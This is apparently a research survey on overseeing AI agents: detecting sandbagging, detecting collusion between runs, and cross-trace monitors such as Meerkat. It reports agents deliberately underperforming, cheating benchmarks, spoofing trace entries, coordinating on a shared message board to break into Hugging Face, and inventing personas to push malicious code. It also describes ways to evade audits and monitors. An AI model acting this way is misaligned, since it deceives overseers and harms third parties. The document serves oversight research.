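Psychologists who suspect a patient of faking memory loss sometimes use a multiple-choice test. A patient who remembers nothing should score about as well as someone guessing. A score well below that suggests that the patient knows the right answers and is avoiding them. GPT-4o-mini's 4% score in arithmetic likewise suggests deliberate underperformance, because guessing among four options would score about 25%.

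*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three small models on questions in four subjects, with instructions to underperform. Accuracy was not significantly below chance in any of the 12 combinations of model and subject. Llama-3-8B instead started favoring certain positions in the list of options.

In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the options to test whether models chose answers by position or content. Each model answered 2,000 ten-option questions in both the original and rotated orders, with honest instructions and with instructions to sandbag. Sandbagging reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 38.0% to 21.7%. It chose the fifth option, E, 51.2% of the time in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation, although the text at E had changed. After the rotation, its accuracy was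 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

The model may still have taken the content into account. It chose E 72.1% of the time when E was right and, if E was right about one time in ten, roughly 47% of the time when E was wrong. It also gave the same letter in both orders for only 37.3% of questions, below the 50% threshold for position-following that Cacioli had set in advance. The main test was therefore ambiguous.

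A strong preference for one position also does not prove hidden knowledge, because a model that did not know the answer might always guess E. The evidence comes from one small model, since the other two barely complied with the instruction to sandbag. Cacioli thinks a more capable model might choose its wrong answers by content and leave no such pattern.

Rewording questions may work more generally. *Same Question, Different Lies* asks each question in several forms and measures how much the answers differ. It compares a sandbagging model to an employee who pretends to struggle to avoid more work. Someone who really struggles has trouble with the same things each time, while someone who is pretending has to decide each time where to fail. The method needs neither the model's weights nor examples of sandbagging. According to *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, the method caught 67%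 of sandbagging at a false alarm rate of 5%.

A sandbagger that fails consistently would be harder to catch. *White Box Control at UK AISI* points out that to sandbag effectively, a model must underperform by a plausible amount and do so consistently across runs. A model could do both by imitating a weaker one, because it would repeat the weaker model's consistent mistakes.

### Adding noise to the weights

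Random changes to a model's weights usually make it perform worse, but they can improve a sandbagging model's performance if they disrupt whatever makes it underperform before they damage the ability itself. Taylor and colleagues added this kind of noise to Cedar and to another sandbagging model, Oak. They divided each model's best score across several noise levels by its score without noise.

The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they were performing well. A starting score of 50% would rise to about 55% in the first case and 52% in the second. Picking the best of several noisy results also produces some improvement by luck. The score typically doubled in models that had only been told to sandbag, so success against a prompted sandbagger is a poor guide to success against a trained one.

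### The auditing game

Cedar and Oak were two of five models that a red team of researchers prepared for a contest. A blue team had to find the sandbaggers without knowing how many there were. It could compare each suspect with a small model it knew was honest. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, then another 80 in which it could also train the models. The table gives the blue team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

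| Model | Actual behaviour | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits of speech | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Its balanced accuracy was 25% and then 42%, both worse than guessing, although five models are too few to estimate a rate. The team probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules required high probabilities to win.

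Yew was a copy of the small honest model, padded to look larger. The team expected a model that size to do better and treated its limitations as suspicious. This mistake is like accusing a firm of collusion after misjudging its costs. Changing the prompt also misled the team, because unrelated prompts raised the scores of some honest models and Cedar improved less than Yew did.

In the second phase, the team trained four of the five models on a single correct worked answer and measured how much their scores rose, but had no time to train Yew. Cedar's gains were large and roughly matched how much it had been holding back, which is how the team caught it. Training Oak on an answer to the hacking challenges would have raised its score on them by about 36 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try this. Training Oak on answers to other tests did not help, because it was sandbagging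 only on the hacking challenges.

Honest models improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and so did the trusted model on a reasoning test. Even for a sandbagger, the gain was a poor measure of C − T. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking challenges by only 13 points, so most of the 36-point gain came from something other than the hidden ability the password unlocked. A worked answer can both stop a model from holding back and teach it how to do the test.

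### Detectors that face an opponent

Most tests of a detector use a fixed sandbagger, but Soopal and colleagues let theirs adapt. They trained small models to fail school mathematics problems whenever the prompt contained a marker announcing an external audit. A text audit then compared answers written with and without the marker, using features such as length and hedging. After each round, the attackers identified how the audit had detected the model and retrained it.

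| Version | Accuracy without marker | Accuracy with marker | AUC of the text audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53.3% | 1.7% | 0.978 |
| After one round | 54.0% | 9.5% | 0.659 |
| After two rounds | 42.5% | 2.5% | 0.560 |

The attackers repeated the final recipe eight times with the same base model. Seven of the resulting models still sandbagged, and the audit missed all seven.

The audit did not check whether the answers were correct. In every version, the marker cut accuracy by at least 40 points, so an overseer with both sets of answers and an answer key could have detected the sandbagging by comparing scores. Retraining hid the difference in style but not in accuracy. To get both sets, however, an overseer has to know which cue triggers the sandbagging or happen to run the test without it.

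The cue may also work only in combination with something else. In eight other models that Soopal and colleagues trained, the marker lowered accuracy by 40 to 84.5 points under one set of instructions, but changed it by between −10.0 and +4.5 points under a shorter set. An overseer who used only the shorter instructions could have missed the sandbagging in all eight models.

Detectors that read activations had a different weakness. One probe had learned to recognise fine-tuning, so it flagged 99% of examples from models that had gone through similar training without learning to sandbag. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* describes a related failure in probes trained on deceptive and honest text. These probes caught 89% of sandbagging when the comparison mixed different models, but only 2% when the honest and sandbagged answers came from the same model. As with the collusion probes that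 detected instructions, what the detector learned depended on the comparison group.

### No run known to be honest

All of these comparisons need a run in which the model performs as well as it can, and an overseer may never observe one. Taylor and colleagues had no data on which they could be sure that a suspect model was not sandbagging. A model that performs badly in every run shows no gap between runs. It also satisfies a form of noninterference, because its performance is the same whether or not it is being tested.

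Because of this objection, a comparison can reveal an ability but cannot prove that a model lacks one. Let M be the model's best score in any condition that gives it no help with the answers. Apart from luck, M cannot be higher than C, so C − T is at least M − T. If a model scores 40% on a test and 70% in casual conversation, it is at least 30 points better than the test suggested. If it scores 40% everywhere, its true ability could be 40% or 90%.

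One reply is to change what the model believes. *Propensities Please* fine-tuned the model Kimi K2.6 on invented documents supporting the claim that high scores on a harmless data-analysis test would count as a sign of danger. When the prompt included that claim, the model sandbagged on 43% of questions before the fine-tuning and 96% after. It never sandbagged on the same test without the claim.

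This makes a hidden tendency easier to see, but it still assumes that the model is honest on the plain version of the test. It can show that a model is willing to sandbag on harmless work, but it doesn't measure how capable the model is at dangerous work. The researchers told Kimi to pursue and hide a goal because they had found no model among 13 that reliably concealed its aims without being told to. They caution that finding no gap proves nothing, since the documents may have failed to convince the model.

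The other response to sandbagging is to make the model try by training it on correct answers to the test. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this whether or not they suspect sandbagging. The score after training can overstate what the model could do before, so M is no longer a lower bound on C. But an overestimate is the safer error when deciding whether to release a possibly dangerous model. The developer also doesn't need to know why the original score was low.

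However, training can fail to bring out the ability. Soopal and colleagues trained a model on 50 correct solutions without the audit marker, and its accuracy with the marker fell from 4% to 1%. In an earlier trial with only 25 questions, solutions that included the marker raised accuracy from 4% to 24%. The examples may have to match the conditions under which the model sandbags, which is difficult when the cue is unknown.

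Developers may have no correct answers to train on for open-ended work such as research. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own attempts, but it has nothing to reinforce if the model avoids making good ones. Jang and colleagues built models that resisted reinforcement learning in this way, though training on examples of good work quickly recovered the ability. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that combining the two kinds of training reliably brought out hidden ability, even when the supervisor could not fully check the work. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* adds that, for this to work, the model must be unable to tell training from deployment.

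### When several models fail together

A model can sandbag without a partner, so a gap between its runs is not evidence of collusion. Sandbagging by a group creates another problem because overseers often treat agreement between models as evidence. Suppose three models can each solve a problem nine times in ten. If their failures are independent, all three will fail only once in 1,000 attempts, so three failures suggest the problem is too hard for them. If the models share a reason to fail, the second and third failures provide no further evidence. An overseer who estimates one model's ability from the others' scores will then set the baseline too low.

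Such models do not have to exchange messages. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a model trained to judge whether other models' answers are dangerous. It judged nearly everything accurately, but it always approved answers that helped with biological weapons if its own copies had written them. The input did not identify who had written each answer. A second copy of the judge would have approved the same answers, so its agreement would not have been evidence that they were safe.

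The judge approved its own copy's answer but called another model's answer to the same question unsafe. It also called its copy's answer to a chemistry question unsafe, so it was able to criticise its copy. Because two answers to one question can differ in how dangerous they are, the overseer should also give the approved answer to a judge from a different model family.

Overlapping mistakes do not by themselves show that models share a plan, because honest models tend to find the same questions hard. If two models each miss 30 of 100 questions independently, they should both miss about nine, but shared difficulty could raise that overlap to 20 without any agreement. An overseer can re-run each model without showing it the others' messages. If the model then succeeds on questions it had missed in the group, the messages probably contributed to the failure. If it still fails, it may lack the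 ability, or it may be responding to the same cue as the others without any contact between them.

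## Coordination between runs that were meant to be separate

Developers often start many runs of a model at once and treat each result as separate evidence, which is a mistake if the agents can influence each other. In 2026, agents in three sets of runs left messages for each other on a shared server or a public website, although nobody had meant them to communicate.

### Independence between runs

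Suppose a developer gives 100 agents the same question, each in its own run, and each agent has a 50% chance of getting it right. If the runs are independent, about 50 agents get it right, with a standard deviation of 5. Now suppose the first agent posts its answer where the other 99 can read it, and they all copy it. Each agent still has a 50% chance of being right, but either all 100 are right or none are. Someone who saw only one agent's answer could not tell whether the agents had worked independently or copied.

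Runs are independent if the probability of the whole set of traces is the product of the probabilities of the individual traces:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂) × … × P(tₙ)

Copying leaves every factor on the right unchanged and alters only the left side, so independence is a property of the set.

Runs can be statistically dependent without any contact between agents. In the tests examined in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a large fraction of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because an outside process killed them. Their stopping times were dependent, but no agent had influenced another. An overseer looking for collusion therefore needs a narrower rule, that nothing an agent does in one run may change the probabilities of what happens in another. This is a form of probabilistic noninterference, which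 requires that a secret not change the probabilities of what an observer sees. Here, one run's behaviour takes the place of the secret.

A shared server can break the separation between runs. In tests METR reports on, agents installed software through the same package server, where each could see what the others were fetching, so they could notice each other before they began to communicate on purpose.

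If the server keeps a log, the overseer may not need to compare traces at all. Here is an invented example:

| Time | Run | Action on the server |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 12 | Posts a request for the answer to question 4 |
| 09:05 | 57 | Reads run 12's post |
| 09:07 | 57 | Posts an answer |
| 09:10 | 12 | Reads run 57's post |

If runs are forbidden to read each other's messages, the 09:05 entry alone proves a violation. Self-composition joins two copies of a program so that a property of two runs can be checked on one combined run. Here the server has already joined the runs, so a hundred runs that share a message board are in effect one run with a hundred trajectories.

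This works only if the overseer knows which server to look at and the log identifies each run. According to OpenAI's technical report on the tests, many of its research runs used the same credentials for the package server. The overseer also has to separate messages from other traffic. The agents used part of the server as a message board, and that part held about 20 million files and folders, of which about 1.2 million were messages or fragments of shared files.

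### The message board at OpenAI

The tests came from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Each agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and has to exploit it to obtain a piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI started tens of thousands of these agents from 7 July and intended each to work alone. METR, working with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them used a message board on the package server between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

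Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags directly, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read their traces and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, yet the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the scorer they imagined.

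A single trace could reveal much of this behavior. The traces included the agents' reasoning, and one agent that found the board wrote, "We've found other agents!" Another wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR searched samples of 10 to 30 traces and found that agents often acknowledged they were doing something unintended. It found no case where an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task.

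Single traces revealed much less about how the group worked. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for others to use. Another sent hundreds of assignments, which the recipients often divided up and passed on. In nine of 30 trajectories that METR picked at random, the agent had received work that originated with this coordinator. More than 90% of 533 agents active on the board before the attack quickly joined it.

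Some of the evidence could not have been in the responsible agent's own trace. Several agents left scripts that would post to the board when the scorer examined their work, after their runs had ended. One of these scripts revealed part of the command that started the scorer. The agent that set up the script never saw the result, but later agents read it on the board and used it.

METR's understanding changed as it received more traces. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR thought the word "PHASEONE" in them referred to a stage of a joint project. A later search for the board's location on the server produced 1,196 traces, which showed that PHASEONE was an agent's name. This search also found agents that had used the board without joining the attack, which a search for the attack could miss.

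OpenAI had several warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and forbidden internet access | None described |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual scanning of the network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and a message board, and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | The package server failed under the agents' traffic | Staff found that agents had taken control of it, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
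| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests involving the package server's accounts | Staff stopped the tests and began a wider investigation |

The last three alarms came from network activity, an outage and account activity, not from a monitor that read traces. By 19 July the attack was over, and Hugging Face had already announced a break-in. Investigators connected the two events by comparing the companies' records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Both investigations had also found the same outside storage account.

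### The wiki posts

Outside researchers found the second case without access to any traces. The collusion.wiki report, by Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues, reconstructs about 18,000 posts, most of them on a little-used German-language wiki. The agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, were working on timed web-research tasks, usually with five questions and long waits between them. They could read the internet but were not supposed to write to it.

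The agents first managed to post on 24 May 2026, and activity jumped on 16 June. They asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. On 20 June, for example, one agent posted a method for avoiding a network restriction, and fourteen minutes later another reported that it had worked. This is good evidence that information passed between agents, provided that the two names belong to different runs. The posts alone are not enough to establish that, because agents chose their own names.

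The wiki's edit history served as the log of a shared resource. It kept every edit longer than 64 characters, so the researchers could restore most of the pages the site's administrator had deleted. But they had only the agents' posts, so they could not read the agents' reasoning or see who read a post without replying. They were also unsure whether the tasks were for training or testing. A developer with the agents' traces could find out much of this.

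The administrator was the first person known to have reacted. By 19 June the deletions were regular enough that an agent noticed their alphabetical order and saved a backup page under a name beginning with "ZZZ". The researchers infer that OpenAI also found out. Internet addresses linked to the company first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the posts almost stopped the next day. Thirty-three such addresses visited on 26 June. The timing makes the inference plausible but does not establish what anyone at OpenAI knew or did.

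Von Arx and her colleagues think these agents were probably a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face. If so, a perfect log of the package server would not have revealed these agents. Agents can also use several channels at once. During the July tests, METR found some agents sharing files through outside services, though most of the communication it found was on the main board.

### The UK government's test runs

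The third case involved far fewer runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models 122 times on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

Most came from one agent's attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer, who refused the code. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog post that reproduces parts of AISI's technical report, includes a summary of the agent's reasoning. The agent planned to delay a comment from its second account "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". On the project's page, the two accounts appeared to agree independently.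 The trace showed that one agent controlled both, so in this respect a single trace was more informative than the public record.

Other parts of the incident involved several runs. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. AISI reports that later agents found and used them. The first agent's trace could show the offer, but to establish whether anyone accepted it, an investigator has to find the same account or file in a later trace.

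Messages between runs can also be false. The technical report, as Willison reproduces it, describes an agent leaving the next one a fake notice claiming that the malicious code had been approved and was waiting to be merged. A later agent that acted on the notice would help carry out the first agent's plan without having agreed to it, and its trace might look like that of an agent finishing approved work.

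AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, when monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff read the agent's activity and stopped all the related runs within an hour of the alarm. They found the other actions only afterwards, when they reviewed the whole set of runs using automated scans and expert readers.

### Missing monitors and false entries

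In both sets of hacking tests, staff had switched off classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI also ran its agents without the instructions it gives released models and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning, but had used it mainly on internal coding work rather than research tests. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. It had intentionally given its agents internet access, so they could reach real people without having to escape from anything. It is not publicly known which monitors covered the agents on the wiki.

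The hacking classifiers would not have been a good test for collusion. OpenAI says they would have flagged high-risk answers in ExploitGym. But the benchmark asks every agent to attack a program, so an honest agent doing its task well would also have triggered them.

Other monitors depend on accurate traces, but METR found false entries in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 traces, or about 7%. In these cases, an agent had interfered with the software that carries out tool calls, so the trace recorded a false result or a command that never ran. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests of this kind. Many agents also wanted to erase earlier parts of their traces, but METR found no case where one succeeded. METR could not rule out better-disguised changes, and its automated search missed some known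 false entries.

OpenAI's report seems to contradict this, saying that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. It may be referring to different logs, but METR received its traces from OpenAI and describes specific false outputs in them. METR's account is therefore the better guide to how far an investigator could trust those traces.

The agents mostly aimed their tampering at the scorer they imagined, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive human reviewers. But the same techniques could also mislead a person, so a reviewer would have to check the trace against another record. If a trace shows that an agent created a file, for example, the file should exist, and if it shows a posted message, the message should be on the server. The agent's own trace also still showed its preparations for a false entry, although METR's automated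 readers had trouble following them.

The message board had a similar weakness, because any agent could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys for checking signatures, and METR counted 429 signed messages. The agents signed messages to avoid confusion among themselves, but signatures would also have made it harder for an overseer to pose as one of them.

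### Would reading each trace have been enough?

These incidents are weaker evidence for comparing runs than their size suggests, because much of the coordination was in plain language. If an agent writes that an attack is outside its task and then joins the attack, an honest run would not produce a similar trace, and a good monitor could flag it from that run alone. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also tested auto-review on some of the runs and found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. Both results come from looking back at a known incident, and OpenAI gives no false alarm rate for either.

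With so many agents involved, even a poor monitor might have caught at least one. If it had only a 1% chance of catching each of 1,200 agents, and its misses were independent, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.99^1200, or about six in a million. However, the misses might not be independent, because most of the agents ran on the same model and shared techniques, so a disguise that got one agent past the monitor could have worked for many others.

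But an alarm about one agent does not show how many others are involved. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using an improvised message board, and they let the run continue. The company says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see the significance of this communication. A flagged trace can look like one agent cheating on a test, but it is much more alarming if a thousand other traces mention the same board.

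The monitor may also misjudge what it reads. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the traces because they were too long for people to read in the time available. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

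An overseer also cannot count on agents writing so openly. These agents were worried about an automatic scorer and seemed to assume that it would not look at their reasoning. If they had hidden their reasons as carefully as they tried to hide how they got the flags, the server log and the links between traces would have mattered much more.

### Searching an archive with Meerkat

Once investigators knew where the message board was, a simple text search found the traces that mentioned it. An overseer who has no such clue needs another way to find traces that belong together. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, built a system called Meerkat for this purpose. It looks for witness sets, the groups of traces that together prove a violation, in four steps:

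1. Convert each trace into a list of numbers, so that traces with similar content have similar numbers.
2. Group similar traces into clusters, and similar clusters into larger ones.
3. Give an AI agent the traces, the clusters and a rule in ordinary language.
4. Let the agent search for groups of traces that break the rule, and have it score each trace by how likely it is to belong to one.

In one example, the archive contains hundreds of requests to a model. One is for a script that encrypts files and saves the key. Another is for a web page that tells readers their files are encrypted and demands bitcoin. Both are parts of a ransomware attack. Clustering puts the two requests near each other, so the agent is more likely to read them together.

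An archive of 600 traces contains about 63 trillion possible groups of six, too many for the agent to check. Clustering reduces the work by letting the agent skip large clusters of ordinary traces and focus on suspicious ones.

Stein and colleagues used eight collections of traces. In the first five, they knew which traces were bad.

| Collection | What Meerkat looked for | Archives | Traces per archive |
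|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | A hacking task split into pieces | 50 | 20–600 |
| Bio misuse | A dangerous biology task split into pieces | 50 | 20–600 |
| ImpossibleBench | Cheating on tasks | 200 | 10–100 |
| TRACE | Cheating on tasks | 200 | 10–100 |
| CUA-SHADE-Arena | Secret sabotage | 200 | 10–100 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Cheating by developers | 10 | 61–364 |
| CyBench | Cheating on tasks | 19 | 3–68 |
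| BountyBench | Cheating on tasks | 9 | 3–32 |

The evaluation compared Meerkat with four other methods: a single-run monitor, a "buffer" monitor that read a selection of traces together, a Bayesian monitor that adapted an earlier method for threats spread over many traces, and an agent that searched the archive without clusters.

The main measure was average precision. To compute it, the researchers ranked the traces from most to least suspicious. Each time they reached a bad trace, they calculated what share of the traces so far were bad, and they averaged these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1. If six of 600 traces are bad, a random order scores about 0.02 on average.

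On the biology tasks, with 100 harmless traces for every piece of the attack, Meerkat scored 0.142 using the model Qwen3.5, while the single-run monitor scored close to zero. A ranking in which every seventh trace is part of the attack would score about the same as Meerkat, and a reviewer using it would find all six pieces after reading 42 traces instead of 600. Meerkat's rankings varied between archives, so a reviewer could do much better or much worse than this. Meerkat's score is a large improvement on chance, but most of the traces near the top of such a ranking would still be harmless.

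Every method did worse on the misuse tasks when the archive had five times as many harmless traces but the same number of bad ones. On ImpossibleBench, most methods still did fairly well with larger archives, but the agent without clusters tended to fail. Meerkat's advantage over the single-run monitor was smaller there because a single trace can be enough to show that an agent cheated.

Letting the agent reason for longer helped in a hard case. Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat ten times at each of four levels of reasoning effort on one archive of hacking requests. The share of searches that ranked the traces better than chance rose from one in ten at the lowest level to five in ten at the highest, which used 13 times as much reasoning. Searches tended either to succeed clearly or to fail, so running several could help. To judge which had worked, the overseer could read each proposed group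 of traces and check whether they fit together.

An attacker who knows how Meerkat works can evade it. Adding text to each piece of an attack, so that the clustering step would scatter the pieces among unrelated traces, cut Meerkat's average precision from 0.10 to 0.01 on ten archives. This method required access to the model that converts traces into numbers. Disguising each piece as coursework or practice required no such access and cut the score to 0.05. The Bayesian monitor scored 0.11 on these archives, slightly above Meerkat's score without either evasion method, so Meerkat was not always the better choice.

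### Cheating in public benchmarks

Meerkat also found violations that nobody had planted. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests how well agents use a computer's command line, and the leading entry on its public ranking had passed 81.8% of the tasks. Stein and colleagues searched 364 traces from this entry and found that the developers' scaffold had been giving the model files with hints. For two tasks, the files clearly contained the exact answer. When they replaced the results of every trace that mentioned these files with results from the next-best entry that used the same model, the score fell to 71.7%, which would have put the entry in 14th place.

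On CyBench, a collection of hacking exercises, Meerkat found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%), across 13 tasks and four models. That was about four times as much as earlier audits had found. On BountyBench, Meerkat found an agent that had failed to attack the real program and built a fake demonstration that satisfied the automatic checker. The researchers confirmed these cases by hand.

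A careful reader could recognise each of these violations from a single trace. For instance, one Terminal-Bench trace shows the agent copying the expected answer from the hint file. The archive search was useful because the bad traces were rare and nobody had read the others closely enough. The only evidence that Meerkat can find violations spread over several harmless-looking traces comes from attacks that researchers constructed.

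Meerkat searches traces after the runs have finished, when the harm may already have happened. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem while agents are still working. Attackers can split a hacking task across many user accounts, so the paper's monitor carries information over from one account to the next.

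## What comparison costs, and when restricting communication is cheaper

The main work in searching an archive is reading, because the runs have already happened. Replay needs new runs for every suspicion. Language models pick their words partly by chance, so an overseer may need hundreds or thousands of runs, rather than the two that would be enough if agents always acted the same way in the same situation. Some runs cannot be repeated at all. Restricting what agents can send each other sometimes takes fewer resources, though it can make them less useful.

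### The price of chance

Suppose a pricing agent raises its price in 50% of runs when its partner's confidential cost is low and in 60% when that cost is high. No finite number of runs can prove that the two rates differ, so the overseer can only estimate them and judge whether the gap is too large to be due to chance.

With n runs per condition and rates near 50%, the measured gap has a standard deviation of √(0.5/n). To keep false alarms at 5%, the overseer raises an alarm only when the gap exceeds 1.645 standard deviations. To catch 80% of real shifts, the true shift e must lie another 0.842 standard deviations above that threshold. Solving e = 2.487 × √(0.5/n) for n gives:

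n ≈ 3.1/e²

| Shift in the agent's behaviour | Runs per condition | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | about 80 | 160 |
| 10 points | about 310 | 620 |
| 5 points | about 1,240 | 2,480 |
| 1 point | about 31,000 | 62,000 |

These figures assume the overseer is looking only for a rise. If the overseer is also looking for a fall, detecting a 10-point shift takes about 390 runs per condition.

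Xu proves that any test for a shift of size e in a nearly even choice needs on the order of 1/e² runs per condition. Each run adds only about 2e² to the relative entropy between the two explanations, so a shift one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many runs to detect. Shifts in rare actions take fewer runs. If honest agents take an action in 1% of runs and colluders take it in 11%, about 70 runs per condition are enough, because chance produces much less variation in how often a rare action occurs.

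Comparing open-ended output takes far more runs. If an agent can produce m possible outputs and the overseer doesn't know how often an honest agent produces each, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to m^(2/3)/e^(4/3) or √m/e², whichever is larger. With e at 0.1, going from four possible outputs to a million multiplies the number of runs by about 1,000. A model can write far more than a million different paragraphs, so the overseer has to choose some part of the output to compare.

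### Choosing what to compare

A monitor's projection is the part of each run that it compares with other runs. Xu shows how much a good projection helps, using the example of the shared assistant that sometimes states another customer's details. In each replay, the other customer's stored value is picked at random from four options, and the assistant words its reply afresh. A leak stays hidden only if all k runs draw the same value, which has probability 4^(1−k).

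| Balanced accuracy | 2 runs compared | 4 runs compared | 8 runs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 87.5% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Monitors told to compare the stated value | 88.4% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Monitors told to block on any difference | 78.9% | 91.9% | 91.2% |

Four runs are nearly enough here because a leak changes the stated value so often. The scores in the last row are misleadingly high because six of the seven models ignored the instruction to block on any difference and compared something more sensible. Clean replies also differ in wording, so a monitor that followed the instruction would block nearly every clean session and score about 50%. Qwen-72B did follow it, and scored 55% with two runs and 54% with eight.

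A narrow projection misses leaks elsewhere in the reply. Xu's projection theorem describes the trade-off for a reply with m fields. A leak appears in field j with probability pⱼ, and field j varies harmlessly between runs with probability qⱼ, independently of the others. The monitor raises an alarm if any field in its projection differs between two runs. Let P be the chance that a leak falls inside the projection, and β the chance that no field inside it varies harmlessly. Then:

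- false alarm rate = 1 − β
- detection rate = 1 − (1 − P)β
- balanced accuracy = (1 + Pβ)/2

Adding a field raises P but lowers β. Suppose a reply has ten fields, each equally likely to contain the leak and each with a 20% chance of varying harmlessly.

| Fields compared | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 20% | 54% |
| 4 | 75% | 59% | 58% |
| 10 | 100% | 89% | 55% |

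No choice of which fields to compare works well. When the fields are all alike, the best number to compare is −1/ln(1 − q), which is about 4.5 here and doesn't depend on how many fields the reply has. Comparison therefore becomes less accurate as replies get longer. With 100 such fields, even the best projection has a balanced accuracy of only 51%.

The overseer can improve detection more by reducing harmless variation than by changing the number of fields. If each field varied in only 1% of comparisons, comparing all ten would give a balanced accuracy of 95%, with false alarms in 10% of clean cases. One way to reduce the variation is to compare what a field means, such as the price or supplier it names, and ignore the wording around it.

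Xu tested the trade-off by having the assistant mention a second personal detail in passing. Some leaks were in the requested field and others in the passing remark. Xu gave the monitors both runs and told them to compare either only the requested field or everything.

| Projection | Leaks caught in the requested field | Leaks caught in the passing remark | Clean sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
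| Requested field only | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Everything | 100.0% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

The theorem implies that comparing everything would flag every clean session. It flagged fewer because some models again did not treat every change of wording as a leak. GPT-4o raised the fewest false alarms, in 6% of clean sessions, but it caught only 40% of the leaks in the passing remark.

The theorem covers a monitor that compares one pair of runs. An overseer could reduce the false alarms by repeating both conditions and comparing how often each field changes; the first table shows what this requires. But more runs don't help with a field the overseer never thinks to compare, which is a serious weakness in detecting collusion because the agents choose where to put the signal.

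The same reasoning suggests that a monitor of many runs should track a few specific links between them, since more raw text also brings more harmless variation. Xu cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) on attacks spread over successive changes to a codebase. Monitors that only saw more history remained easy to evade. When a monitor that followed suspicious links from one change to the next was added, the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection fell from 93% to 47%.

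### When collusion is rare

Suppose one run in 10,000 is collusive, and a test catches 90% of collusive runs with a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million runs, 100 are collusive, and the test catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 honest runs, so fewer than 1% of the runs it flags are collusive.

For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%. Even if the test raised no false alarms, the overseer would need to try it on about 33,000 runs known to be honest to be 95% confident that its rate was that low.

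An overseer can use fewer resources by running a rough test on everything and a second test only on the runs it flags. If the second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it flags 81 collusive runs and about 100 honest ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms are genuine. The overseer runs the second test on about 10,000 runs instead of a million. Replay works better as the second test than the first because each replay takes a lot of compute. However, the two tests' mistakes may not be independent. If two honest agents use an unusual shorthand, a monitor that reads their messages could flag them, and a replay that rewords the messages could flag them again because their behavior changes.

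### Short replays and long runs

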